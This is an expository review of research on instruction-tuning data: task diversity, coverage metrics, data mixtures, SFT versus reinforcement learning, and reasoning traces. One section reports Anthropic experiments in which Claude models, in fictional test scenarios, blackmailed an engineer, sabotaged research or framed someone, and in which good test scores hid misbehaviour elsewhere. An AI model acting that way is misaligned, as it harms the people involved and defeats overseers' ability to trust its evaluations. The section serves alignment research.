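Counting tasks becomes impractical when instructions come from chat logs or from another model, because nobody has sorted them into tasks. Researchers can instead use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TCIA*, measure the difference between two instructions as

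1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so the measure is 0. Averaging the measure over many pairs gives a score for a whole dataset.

Ma and colleagues used this score to compare methods in which a language model repeatedly expands a set of instructions. Some results were repetitive. For example, an earlier method called WizardLM rewrote a request to summarise a meeting in three rounds and added a demand for key metrics each time. The average distance can also rise because instructions drift away from the intended task, so the researchers measured how many of the new instructions were still relevant.

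An average can also hide gaps, since two tight clusters far apart may score as highly as a collection that fills the space between them. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, measure coverage instead. They reduce each instruction's embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map, divide the map into a 500 × 500 grid, and count the cells that contain more than one instruction.

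They combine this with "information depth", an estimate of how much a model can learn from an example. To calculate it, they train a model on a small random sample of other instructions and measure how much its loss on the example falls. They divide this fall by the length of the answer and multiply it by the number of skills or pieces of knowledge the instruction requires. They then rank each example only against others in the same part of the map, because creative writing, for instance, tends to have higher losses than mathematics or code.

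Wu and colleagues drew 36 datasets of 20,000 instructions each from a pool of 2 million, varying depth and coverage separately. They trained a model on each dataset and fitted the equation

log L = β₀ + β₁ log D + β₂ log S

L is the trained model's loss on held-out examples, D is depth and S is coverage. Both β₁ and β₂ were negative, so greater depth and wider coverage were associated with lower loss. Depth and coverage together explained more than 70% of the variation in log L.

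This is evidence that coverage helps at a fixed number of examples, but it is weaker evidence about unseen tasks. The examples reserved for testing were a random 20% of the same pool, so a training set that covers more of the map resembles the test set more closely, and we should expect some improvement for that reason.

The researchers then used the two measures to choose training data. They divided the map into as many patches as they wanted examples and took the example with the greatest depth from each patch. On two benchmarks judged by a language model, models trained on these examples did better than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. On the harder benchmark, training on the whole pool could be worse than training on a subset.

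The same method worked in mathematics, where the range of tasks is much narrower. A model trained on 20,000 selected examples scored 62.2% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 58.6% for one trained on 100,000 random examples. Wu and colleagues think depth matters more than coverage for this kind of reasoning. The result supports careful selection more than variety alone.

### The training mixture of Olmo 3

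Ettinger and colleagues list the data for the more recent Olmo 3 models by source and subject rather than counting tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning, had 2.27 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, had 2.15 million. The table groups their sources into broader categories.

| Kind of example | Share in Think | Share in Instruct |
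|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 20% | 21% |
| Mathematics and science | 42% | 17% |
| Programming | 30% | 15% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | none listed | 22% |
| Tool use | none listed | 11% |
| Safety | 4% | 5% |
| Multilingual | 4% | 5% |
| FLAN | none listed | 4% |
| Other | under 1% | under 1% |

Repeating a problem with different solutions adds ways to solve it but doesn't add tasks. The largest source for Think has 752,997 mathematics examples but only about 47,000 distinct problems, because it repeats each problem 16 times with different solutions.

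To choose the Think mixture, Ettinger and colleagues first trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples from one collection. They then added up to 100,000 examples from one further source at a time. Each of the five additions raised the average over nine benchmarks, from 39.2 to between 40.9 and 47.3. Because these runs added both quantity and variety, it is unclear which helped. In two other runs, they replaced the collection's programming examples with those from another source, and the average fell to 34.5 and 36.9.

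For Instruct, they started with 100,000 examples from an already varied mixture. Adding one source at a time changed the average over eight benchmarks much less, from 29.0 to between 27.0 and 30.9. This is consistent with diminishing returns once a mixture is broad, although the benchmarks and training data also differed between the two sets of experiments. Both sets used versions of OLMo 2, an older model, so the best mixture for Olmo 3 may be different.

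The averages also hide trade-offs. In the Instruct experiments, adding examples with precise instructions raised the IFEval score from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a programming score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding safety examples gave the lowest average, 27.0, but none of the eight benchmarks tested safety. Developers may reasonably keep data that lower an average if the average doesn't measure something they want. Ettinger and colleagues found that most sources helped on at least one benchmark, and they included at least part of every dataset they tested.

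### Wider tasks against more of the same

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DIVE*, compared variety and quantity more directly, using tasks in which a model calls tools such as web search, databases and code. To create each task, they had a language model run real tools first and then write a question that the results could answer, which ensures that the tools can reach an answer. They gathered 373 tools, some for general use and others for finance, biology, medicine and academic research.

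They first compared two sets of 48,000 training examples, both with solutions from the same larger model. One set contained research questions that needed only two tools, for searching and browsing the web, while the other used all 373 tools. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 22.5 with the narrow set and 32.2 with the wide one. Longer solutions cannot explain the wide set's higher score, because it averaged 11 tool calls per task, compared with 15 for the narrow set.

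In another comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the varied set at 12,000 examples while widening its tools from one field to four. They kept the narrow set to web research tasks and increased it from 12,000 to 48,000 examples. Widening the tools consistently gave better results on benchmarks outside the training data, with as few as a quarter of the examples. Adding web research examples mainly improved the model's performance on similar tasks, and at larger sizes it sometimes worsened its performance on other tasks.

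They also tested whether new combinations of familiar tools were enough. Starting with finance, they increased the data from 12,000 to 48,000 examples in two ways. One used new combinations of the same finance tools, and the other also added tools from other fields. The number of distinct combinations grew at a similar rate in both. Scores levelled off sooner when the tools stayed the same, so the variety of tools mattered as well as the number of combinations.

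The varied data may have produced better results partly because it more closely matched the tests. Three of the nine benchmarks concern finance or medicine, fields that the wide set covered and the web research set did not target. After training on the full wide set, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 2.0% to 28.0% on a benchmark for financial agents, but only from 10.8% to 13.2% on software engineering, which was not one of the training fields.

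Developers who need many kinds of tool can also simulate them. In about 200,000 of Ettinger and colleagues' tool-use examples, a language model simulates the tools, which include 42,600 different functions. About 29,000 others use real tools but cover only 11 functions. Though less varied, the examples with real tools more often need several steps. Chen and colleagues avoided simulated tools because they can return unreliable answers, which makes a task harder to check.

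Evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Forge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to ten optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. They conclude that task variety improves performance on other benchmarks more than the quantity of data does. The average over five benchmarks outside the training data was 50.4 before training, 53.0 after training on three tasks and 53.6 after training on ten. Training on three tasks therefore gave most of the gain, and the further 0.6 points could easily be noise. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeated runs on GPQA, one of the five benchmarks, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

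Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of each of the same ten tasks. The average on the other benchmarks fell from 50.4 to 38.4, and the IFEval score fell from 73.5 to 55.8. The ten tasks have different rules, but all require finding the best solution to a formal puzzle, and every training answer came from the same larger model. The tuned model may have learned the larger model's way of answering puzzles and lost some of its more general abilities.

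## Whether the model reads the instruction or memorises the task

A model can do well on its training tasks without using the instructions. Suppose the training data contain only film reviews to classify and English sentences to translate into French. The input alone reveals the task, so a model that ignores the instruction will still give the right answer. That model will fail when a user asks for a summary of a review.

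The main argument for task variety is that more tasks make such shortcuts less useful:

1. With few tasks, a model can reach a low loss by recognising the task and ignoring the wording of the instruction.
2. With many tasks, one general rule for using the instruction fits the data better than a long list of special cases.
3. A general rule also works for instructions that the model has not seen.

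A large network might memorise thousands of tasks, or learn a rule that works only for instructions much like those in training. Ordinary datasets are poor tests of this because their tasks differ in difficulty and format, and may have appeared in the pretraining data.

### String-rewriting experiments

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, tested the argument on an artificial task. The model receives a rule, x → y, and a string of letters. It must replace the leftmost x in the string with y. For the rule iss → art and the string "mississipi" (the paper's spelling), the steps are:

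1. Find the leftmost "iss", which splits the string into m + iss + issipi.
2. Put "art" in its place, which gives m + art + issipi.
3. Leave the second "iss" alone and write "martissipi".

The researchers trained small networks from scratch, so pretraining could not have taught them the task. They fixed the training set at one million examples and varied the number of rules, so 200 rules would leave 5,000 examples of each, and 100,000 rules would leave only 10. They tested each network on 100,000 examples with new rules.

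Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, and networks trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came suddenly, at around 400 rules. More examples of each rule cannot explain it, because the successful networks had fewer. The result fits the idea that a general procedure becomes easier to learn than a list of special cases once the list is long enough. The evidence for memorisation is indirect, though, because it comes from failures on new rules and not from inspecting the networks.

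In another version of the task, between 10% and 50% of the training examples had a rule that did not apply to the string, such as iss → art for "canada". Networks trained on fewer than about 400 rules simply copied the string whenever the rule was new, whether or not it applied. With more rules, they learned both to check whether a rule applied and to carry it out.

### Narrow rule families and uneven mixtures

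Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too similar. Zhang and colleagues built three families of rules from patterned strings: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) and mirrored sequences (abccbaabc). Networks trained on highly repetitive strings from one family could apply new rules with the same number of repetitions, but their accuracy on rules with fewer repetitions was zero. Combining the first two families did not help.

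Networks trained on 5,000 rules from all three families reached high accuracy on less patterned rules and also handled rules with no pattern. With 500 rules, they still failed. Both the number and the variety of rules therefore mattered, and a network could learn a rule that worked throughout one family but did not work outside it.

Varying the training strings also improved accuracy and partly made up for having fewer rules. In one experiment, x occurred once in every training string but between one and 20 times in the test strings. After training on 1,000 rules, accuracy was 41%. It rose to 94% when the training strings contained x 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 500 rules, training on these mixed strings gave 62%, compared with at most 7% when every string contained x the same number of times.

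Real collections rarely contain equal numbers of examples for each task, so the researchers also tried uneven mixtures. With 10,000 rules or more, accuracy held up however unevenly they divided the examples, but with 1,000 rules it fell steeply when the division was very uneven. They attribute the drop to rare rules having little effect on training, which leaves the network with fewer than 500 effective rules.

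That explanation is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues treat a rule as hardly visible if it has less than 0.1% of the examples, but 0.1% of a million is still 1,000 examples, and a handful per rule was enough in the even mixtures. The problem may be that a few common rules dominate the loss, so the network gains little from learning a procedure that also covers the rest.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of how far a learned rule should carry over. They study a simplified network that sees solved examples in its prompt and must predict the next output. Each task is a set of weights w, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

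y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + noise

Suppose one family of training tasks depends only on the first and second inputs, and another only on the second and third. The theory predicts success on a new task that uses the first and third inputs, a combination absent from training, because the training families together cover both. It predicts failure on a task that depends on a fourth input, and the error grows as the task depends more on that input. More tasks from the same two families would not help. The network in this theory learns from solved examples, not written instructions, so the parallel with instruction tuning is loose. But the theory gives a reason to expect that variety extends what a model can do only within the range that the training tasks jointly cover.

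### From letter strings to language

Zhang and colleagues chose rewriting partly because it can express any computation. Any program can be written as a Markov algorithm, which is an ordered list of rewriting rules that a computer applies repeatedly. A network that applied rules perfectly could therefore, in principle, run any program given to it in this form. In practice, errors would accumulate over many rewrites. Applying a given rule is also a different skill from working out which rules a problem needs.

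A bigger difficulty is that every rule asks for the same operation. By Wei and colleagues' standard for FLAN, 1,000 rewriting rules would all belong to one type of task, so a new rule is a much smaller step than going from translation to summarising. Instructions in ordinary language can also be ambiguous or rely on background knowledge. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may leave out the effects of language and of knowledge from pretraining. The threshold of 400 rules does not estimate how many tasks a language model needs. Scores in real collections rose gradually as researchers added tasks.

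To check that the result did not depend on training from scratch, the researchers tuned a pretrained model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It could already replace words, so they made the task harder. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. For example, when told to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by three, it had to write "grj". They used 40,000 training sentences, 40% of which needed no change.

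When trained on few different instructions, Llama 2 handled only the sentences that needed no change. With more, it learned the whole operation. At 9,000 instructions, halving the data evenly did no harm, but cutting it unevenly lowered accuracy. This matches the pattern in the small networks, though the test still covered only one artificial operation.

In a more practical experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of 20,000 programming examples with general requests from Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 model-written instructions. The table gives the average score on four programming tests.

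| General examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | CodeQwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| 3,000 | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| 4,000 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 5,000 | 64.5% | 66.9% |

Replacing a small share of the programming examples with other tasks improved performance on programming. The gain was about three points at best, and most of it disappeared for DeepSeek-Coder when general requests made up a quarter of the data. Both models tested were base models, so the general requests may have taught them to handle instructions, which they could then do on programming tasks too. *Only-IF* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, concludes that variety within a limited field does not ensure robust performance on new instructions, and that the data need to span different fields.

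### The answer-format objection

A tuned model may do better on new tasks because it understands the instruction, or because it has learned what an answer should look like. FLAN did much worse on unseen tasks when Wei and colleagues trained it without instructions, so exposure to many tasks does not explain the whole benefit. But an instruction conveys both the task and the form of the answer, so removing all of it cannot show which part the model used.

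Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested whether a model reads the instruction or memorises the task. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, which includes a written definition of each task. In one version of the data, they replaced the definition of every classification task with a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of all other tasks. Models trained and tested with these reduced definitions scored almost as well on new tasks as models trained and tested with the originals. This held for 10 to 800 examples per task.

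They also replaced the solved examples in the training prompts with ones that had the right format but incorrect answers. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200 or more, models trained with correct solved examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng then compared tuning with random guessing. On the classification tasks, the untuned model gave a permitted label only 27% of the time and the correct answer 12.8% of the time. Training on a single example of each task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. Picking a permitted label at random gave the correct answer 42.6% of the time, so the whole gain at that stage could have come from learning to answer with one of the labels.

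The objection is strongest for classification with very little data. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, well above guessing. Kung and Peng also restricted T0, the earlier model tuned on many tasks, to the permitted labels, so that format errors could not affect its score. Its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, which is 8.7 points above chance, so format errors had hidden much of T0's ability.

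The experiments with altered prompts have another weakness. When Kung and Peng reduced the definitions, each prompt still contained two solved examples from which the model could infer the task. When they used wrong examples, the prompt still contained the definition. In each case, the model may have relied on the information that was left intact. Wrong examples at test time did lower scores, so the tuned models were using the answers in the examples as well as their format.

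Broader instruction data also seem to make a model depend more on the definition. Kung and Peng tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on the dataset of the same name, with reduced definitions. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, while its classification accuracy fell less, from 45.1% to 41.7%. Free-text tasks are harder to infer without a definition because they have no list of labels to indicate what is wanted. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and they note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree.

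*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives more reason to think so. Base models began to follow instructions after training on answers alone, without the instructions. Training on one narrow task, such as writing poems from titles or solving mathematical word problems, also led them to follow other requests. This suggests that some of the ability is already in the base model and that almost any training on answers can bring it out. Task variety would then be unnecessary for basic instruction following, although it could still make a model better and more reliable at it.

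### Fixed prompts and the comparison with reinforcement learning

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) moved the dispute from the data to the training method. One of their tests is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new rule.

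Under the training rule, a jack counts as 10, so a jack, a seven, a four and a three make 24 by addition (10 + 7 + 4 + 3). Under the new rule, a jack counts as 11 and the same sum gives 25, so making 24 requires a different formula, such as (11 − 3) × (7 − 4). A model that has learned to treat a jack as 10 will produce a formula that no longer works.

The other test is street navigation. In training, the model chooses compass directions such as "north", and in the test it must use relative ones such as "left". Chu and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model a first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation for each. The table shows performance under the new rule, measured by games solved for cards and correct steps for navigation.

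| Test | After the first round | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The damage from further SFT is much clearer than the benefit from reinforcement learning, which was only three or four points in the card game. The benefit also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. In the text version, ten rounds of checking raised performance by 6.0 points, and one round raised it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning also needed a first round of SFT, without which the model wrote long, unstructured replies and did not improve. After too much SFT, however, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance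 under the new rule.

These training sets varied the cards and routes but never the rule. An instruction that never changes carries no information, so a model can ignore it during training without doing worse. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) proposed that this caused much of the failure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

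A test of this explanation gave models Sokoban prompts that told them to answer with numbers instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", but scored the answers by the old commands, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. After SFT with a fixed prompt, Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%. When the test accepted only numbers, both scored zero. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

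The researchers then varied that part. In Sokoban, each training example used four random words as the commands and gave their meanings. In the card game, the values of the face cards changed from example to example. The training answers contained no written reasoning for either game.

| Test | Qwen, fixed prompt | Qwen, varied prompts | Llama, fixed prompt | Llama, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
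| Sokoban, original commands | 98% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Sokoban, numbers as commands | 0% | 89% | 0% | 91% |
| Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | 19% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| Cards, face cards count as 10 | 61% | 78% | 71% | 82% |
| Cards, face cards count as 5 | 23% | 71% | 0% | 64% |
| Cards, face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 6% |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failure on new commands. This is good evidence that variety helps, because the method and the type of task stayed the same while the instruction began to matter. It also shows that SFT does not inevitably produce the poor results that Chu and colleagues found.

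Varied prompts hardly helped in the last row's test, which uses the same new rule as Chu and colleagues, so this settles only part of the dispute. Numbers above 10 never appeared in the training games, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read a new rule. Models trained with reinforcement learning reached 80% and 76% in this test, but they could write out their reasoning. Training on written reasoning steps closed that gap without reinforcement learning. Varied prompts also gave little or no help on harder Sokoban puzzles.

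Lin and colleagues tested only two tasks and two models, and they reported the version of each model with the best average score on these same tests. That choice probably inflated every method's scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to about 90%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, and proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap in models that process images and text.

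In Choi, training on one fixed instruction made small models less sensitive to paraphrases. This result need not conflict with the fixed-prompt explanation, because all of the paraphrases asked for the same judgement with the same two labels, and a model that had learned to ignore the instruction would do equally well on every one. A test of whether the model reads the instruction needs instructions that call for different answers.

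### Conflict between tasks and single-task experts

Adding tasks can also hurt performance. Training on one task changes weights that another depends on, so a model trained on both may do worse on one of them than a model trained on it alone, an effect called negative transfer. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, compared the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 with "experts", each trained on a single task. They counted every prompt template as a task, which gave 296 tasks from 36 datasets. For each task, they added small trainable layers to a 3-billion-parameter T5 and left its original weights unchanged.

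The conflict was large on the training tasks, where the experts averaged 57.7 against T0's 47.3. The researchers used a search program to choose an expert for each task by comparing examples. These scores are for tasks the models had seen, but users mostly want an instruction-tuned model to handle new ones.

More surprisingly, an expert trained with one template on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, averaged 54.6% on 11 unseen datasets, while T0 averaged 51.4%. The expert did much better at choosing story endings (97.1% against 84.9%) but worse on RTE, an entailment dataset (49.5% against 60.6%). Most of its advantage came from tests that involve finishing a sentence or story, which resemble its training task.

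Only seven of the 296 experts beat T0, and Jang and colleagues identified the best one by its scores on the same 11 datasets. With so many candidates, some would probably score well by chance. On 13 other tasks, which are a fairer check, the same expert beat T0 by only 1.3 points. Picking a single training task in advance would usually have given a worse model than training on all of them.

The best expert also depended on the kind of test. One trained to summarise dialogues beat T0 by 6.8 points on eight unseen writing tasks, but was 9.2 points worse on the 11 classification datasets. Choosing an expert automatically for each new task gave 53.5% on the classification datasets, slightly better than T0, but did 5.4 points worse on the writing tasks. A perfect choice would have given 63.4% on the classification datasets, so the right expert often existed but was hard to find without the test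 answers.

These results count against the idea that adding tasks always helps, and they show that one closely related task can help more than hundreds of unrelated ones. They are weaker evidence against task variety, because T0's tasks came from only 36 datasets, about eight from each. Conflict between tasks may also do less harm in larger models. Jang and colleagues tested no model above 11 billion parameters, and in the Flan Collection experiments, larger models could be trained on more tasks before their scores on trained tasks began to fall.

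### Narrow training for safe behaviour

The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tests put the model in a fictional situation where it can pursue its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

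The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which it behaved properly, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Yet this direct training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations like those in the original test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test, but this good score was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. In situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such examples.

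Training examples less similar to the test generalised better. In these examples, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice, so the model does not choose an action itself. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of direct training, and the resulting model also did better in an audit.

This result depended on the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles for it more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, only slightly below where it started, so greater distance from the test was not enough on its own. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that well-reasoned answers help than that variety does.

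Another experiment tested variety more directly, using reinforcement learning on harmful requests. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions from the developer. The tools were never useful for the request, but misbehaviour on the fictional tests still fell somewhat faster than with plain conversations alone.

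## Training on reasoning with written steps

Training on answers that showed the working helped models cope with unfamiliar arithmetic in Lin and colleagues' card game. Developers can include the working in a training example or leave it out. Suppose a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 15. How many pens are left? The table shows three answers a developer could pair with this question.

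| Kind of example | Answer the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 69 |
| With steps | 7 boxes of 12 pens make 84 pens. 84 − 15 = 69. The answer is 69. |
| With a long chain of thought | 7 × 12 = 74. Wait, 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, so it is 84. 84 − 15 = 69. Check: 69 + 15 = 84, and 84 ÷ 12 = 7. The answer is 69. |

If the training example gives only the answer, the model has to multiply and subtract before it writes anything, and the loss covers only "69". If the example includes the steps, the model makes two smaller predictions, first 84 from the question and then 69 from "84 − 15 =". Suppose a model gives 69 a probability of 0.05 straight after the question, but gives 84 a probability of 0.7 and, once 84 is in the text, gives 69 a probability of 0.9. Writing the steps raises its chance of success from 5% to 63% (0.7 × 0.9). However, an early mistake can carry through to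 the answer. A model that writes 74 instead of 84 and doesn't correct it will answer 59.

The steps may also help with other problems, whereas the answer, 69, applies only to this one. Many word problems require multiplying and then subtracting, and checking a result is useful outside arithmetic too. Programmers run code on a test case, and physicists check that the units match. If training on mathematics strengthens a general habit of checking, the model should also improve in other subjects.

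### Early tests on T5 models

Longpre and colleagues also retrained their 3-billion-parameter T5 without the Flan Collection's chain-of-thought examples and had it reason step by step on BIG-Bench Hard. The zero-shot score fell from 33.9 to 18.2 and the few-shot score from 35.2 to 12.0.

Other changes to the training data lowered the zero-shot score about as much as removing the written steps did, so that drop is weaker evidence for written steps than it looks. The score fell to 15.7 without reversed tasks, 13.8 without balanced sources and 18.6 without few-shot prompts. A T5 trained only on the original FLAN data, which has no chain-of-thought prompts, scored 26.0.

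Longpre and colleagues also ran an experiment that left out one source of training examples at a time. Leaving out the chain-of-thought examples lowered the average score on a group of reasoning datasets from 41.4 to 29.1, while leaving out any other source never lowered it below 38.6. But they do not count these datasets as held out, so the result is better evidence about learning to write reasoning steps than about unseen tasks.

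Many newer models already write out their reasoning, but careless tuning can stop them from doing so. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes tuning Qwen3-8B on mathematics examples with an empty reasoning part. The model quickly stopped producing valid reasoning on school mathematics problems. Its reasoning also collapsed on chemistry questions, but it kept much more of it on programming problems.

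The Flan Collection had written reasoning for only nine datasets. *The CoT Collection* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) added 1.84 million rationales, or short explanations, across 1,060 Flan tasks, counting each prompt applied to a dataset as a task. OpenAI's Codex model wrote the rationales, following six to eight handwritten examples for each group of similar tasks. The prompt gave Codex the correct answer first, so the rationales justify a known answer. This produced better explanations, perhaps because Codex did not also have to solve the problem.

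Kim and colleagues used this data to train Flan-T5 further, then tested it zero-shot on BIG-Bench Hard, which they count as 27 datasets.

| Model | Step by step | Direct answer | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 34.06 | 37.14 | 35.60 |
| The same, after the CoT Collection | 38.40 | 36.18 | 37.29 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 38.57 | 40.99 | 39.78 |
| The same, after the CoT Collection | 42.20 | 42.56 | 42.38 |

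The paper's headline gains are 4.34 points for the smaller model and 2.60 for the larger one, but the first figure covers only step-by-step answers and the second averages both ways of answering. The smaller model gained more on step-by-step answers (4.34 points versus 3.63), while the larger one gained more on the average (2.60 versus 1.69).

Before this training, both models did better when they answered directly. A user who always chose the better way of answering would have gained only 1.3 points from the training with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger one. The gains were uneven across tasks. When the larger model wrote out steps, its score rose from 28.8 to 41.8 at tracking three objects as they changed places, but fell from 66.4 to 55.4 at working out the order of three objects from clues.

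Extra training alone probably does not explain the step-by-step gains. Kim and colleagues also trained the original T5 on the CoT Collection without the Flan data. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.95 when reasoning step by step, 3.89 points above Flan-T5, although the Flan Collection has about eight times as many examples as the CoT Collection.

### Mathematics traces and other subjects

Since 2025, researchers have trained models on much longer chains of thought, or reasoning traces, that other models wrote while solving problems. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether traces from mathematics also help in other subjects. Their main model was Qwen3-14B-Base, with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each:

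- **Long traces:** mathematics problems with solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each solution has an exploratory trace followed by a short step-by-step solution, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.
- **Short solutions:** the same examples without the exploratory trace. The steps of the final solution remain, so this is not answer-only data.
- **Human solutions:** the same problems with human-written solutions from a public collection, NuminaMath. These are typically short, and some have missing steps.
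- **Countdown:** an arithmetic game, with long traces by Qwen3-32B.

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 29 from 3, 7 and 8, a player might try 3 × 8 + 7, get 31, go back and find 3 × 7 + 8. A trace includes the failed attempt as well as the solution. The game requires trial and error but very little mathematical knowledge.

| Test | Before training | Long traces | Short solutions | Human solutions | Countdown |
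|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 91.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 41.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

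Training on mathematics with long traces raised the science score from 44.1% to 63.3%, while training on the same problems without the traces raised it to 48.3%. The paper's appendix lists the starting score as 41.8%, which would make both gains slightly larger. Chance is unlikely to explain the higher score, because three training runs with different random seeds averaged 63.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

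Some of the gain probably comes from the model reasoning for longer during the test. The average science answer grew from about 1,000 tokens before training to 9,000 after. But length alone is not enough, since early in training the model wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer and scored below 30%.

The Countdown results are the best evidence that procedures learned on one task can carry over to others. A model trained on this one game did much better at competition mathematics, and better at science and programming, than a model trained on real mathematics problems with short solutions. It did worse on broad knowledge, where trial and error helps less. In the *Forge* experiments, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning on ten formal puzzles lowered scores on other benchmarks. The two studies used different models and data, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

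Transfer from Countdown also depended on the base model. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but starts out weaker at mathematics. After training on Countdown, its MATH500 score rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough knowledge of a subject before it can apply general procedures to it.

Training on human-written solutions lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's scores on all six tests in the table, although the questions were the same as those used with the model-written solutions. A researcher who used only this dataset might have concluded that supervised fine-tuning doesn't transfer. Ren and colleagues attribute the lower scores to low-quality solutions. But the human solutions also differ in style from the model-written ones, and another Qwen model's style may be easier for a Qwen model to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate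 the effect of quality.

Training on programming can also improve mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model on about 20,000 programming traces, its AIME score rose to 60.3%, far above where it started but below the 66.0% from mathematics traces. Its LiveCodeBench score rose to 66.9%, compared with 55.1% from mathematics traces, so each kind of trace helped most in its own subject.

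### The dip and recovery during training

The benefits of long traces appeared slowly. Ren and colleagues trained the model for 640 steps, or eight passes through the data, and tested it along the way. The table shows averages over three runs with long mathematics traces.

| Training steps | Science | Programming | Following instructions | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
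| 20 | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 80 (one pass through the data) | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 320 | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

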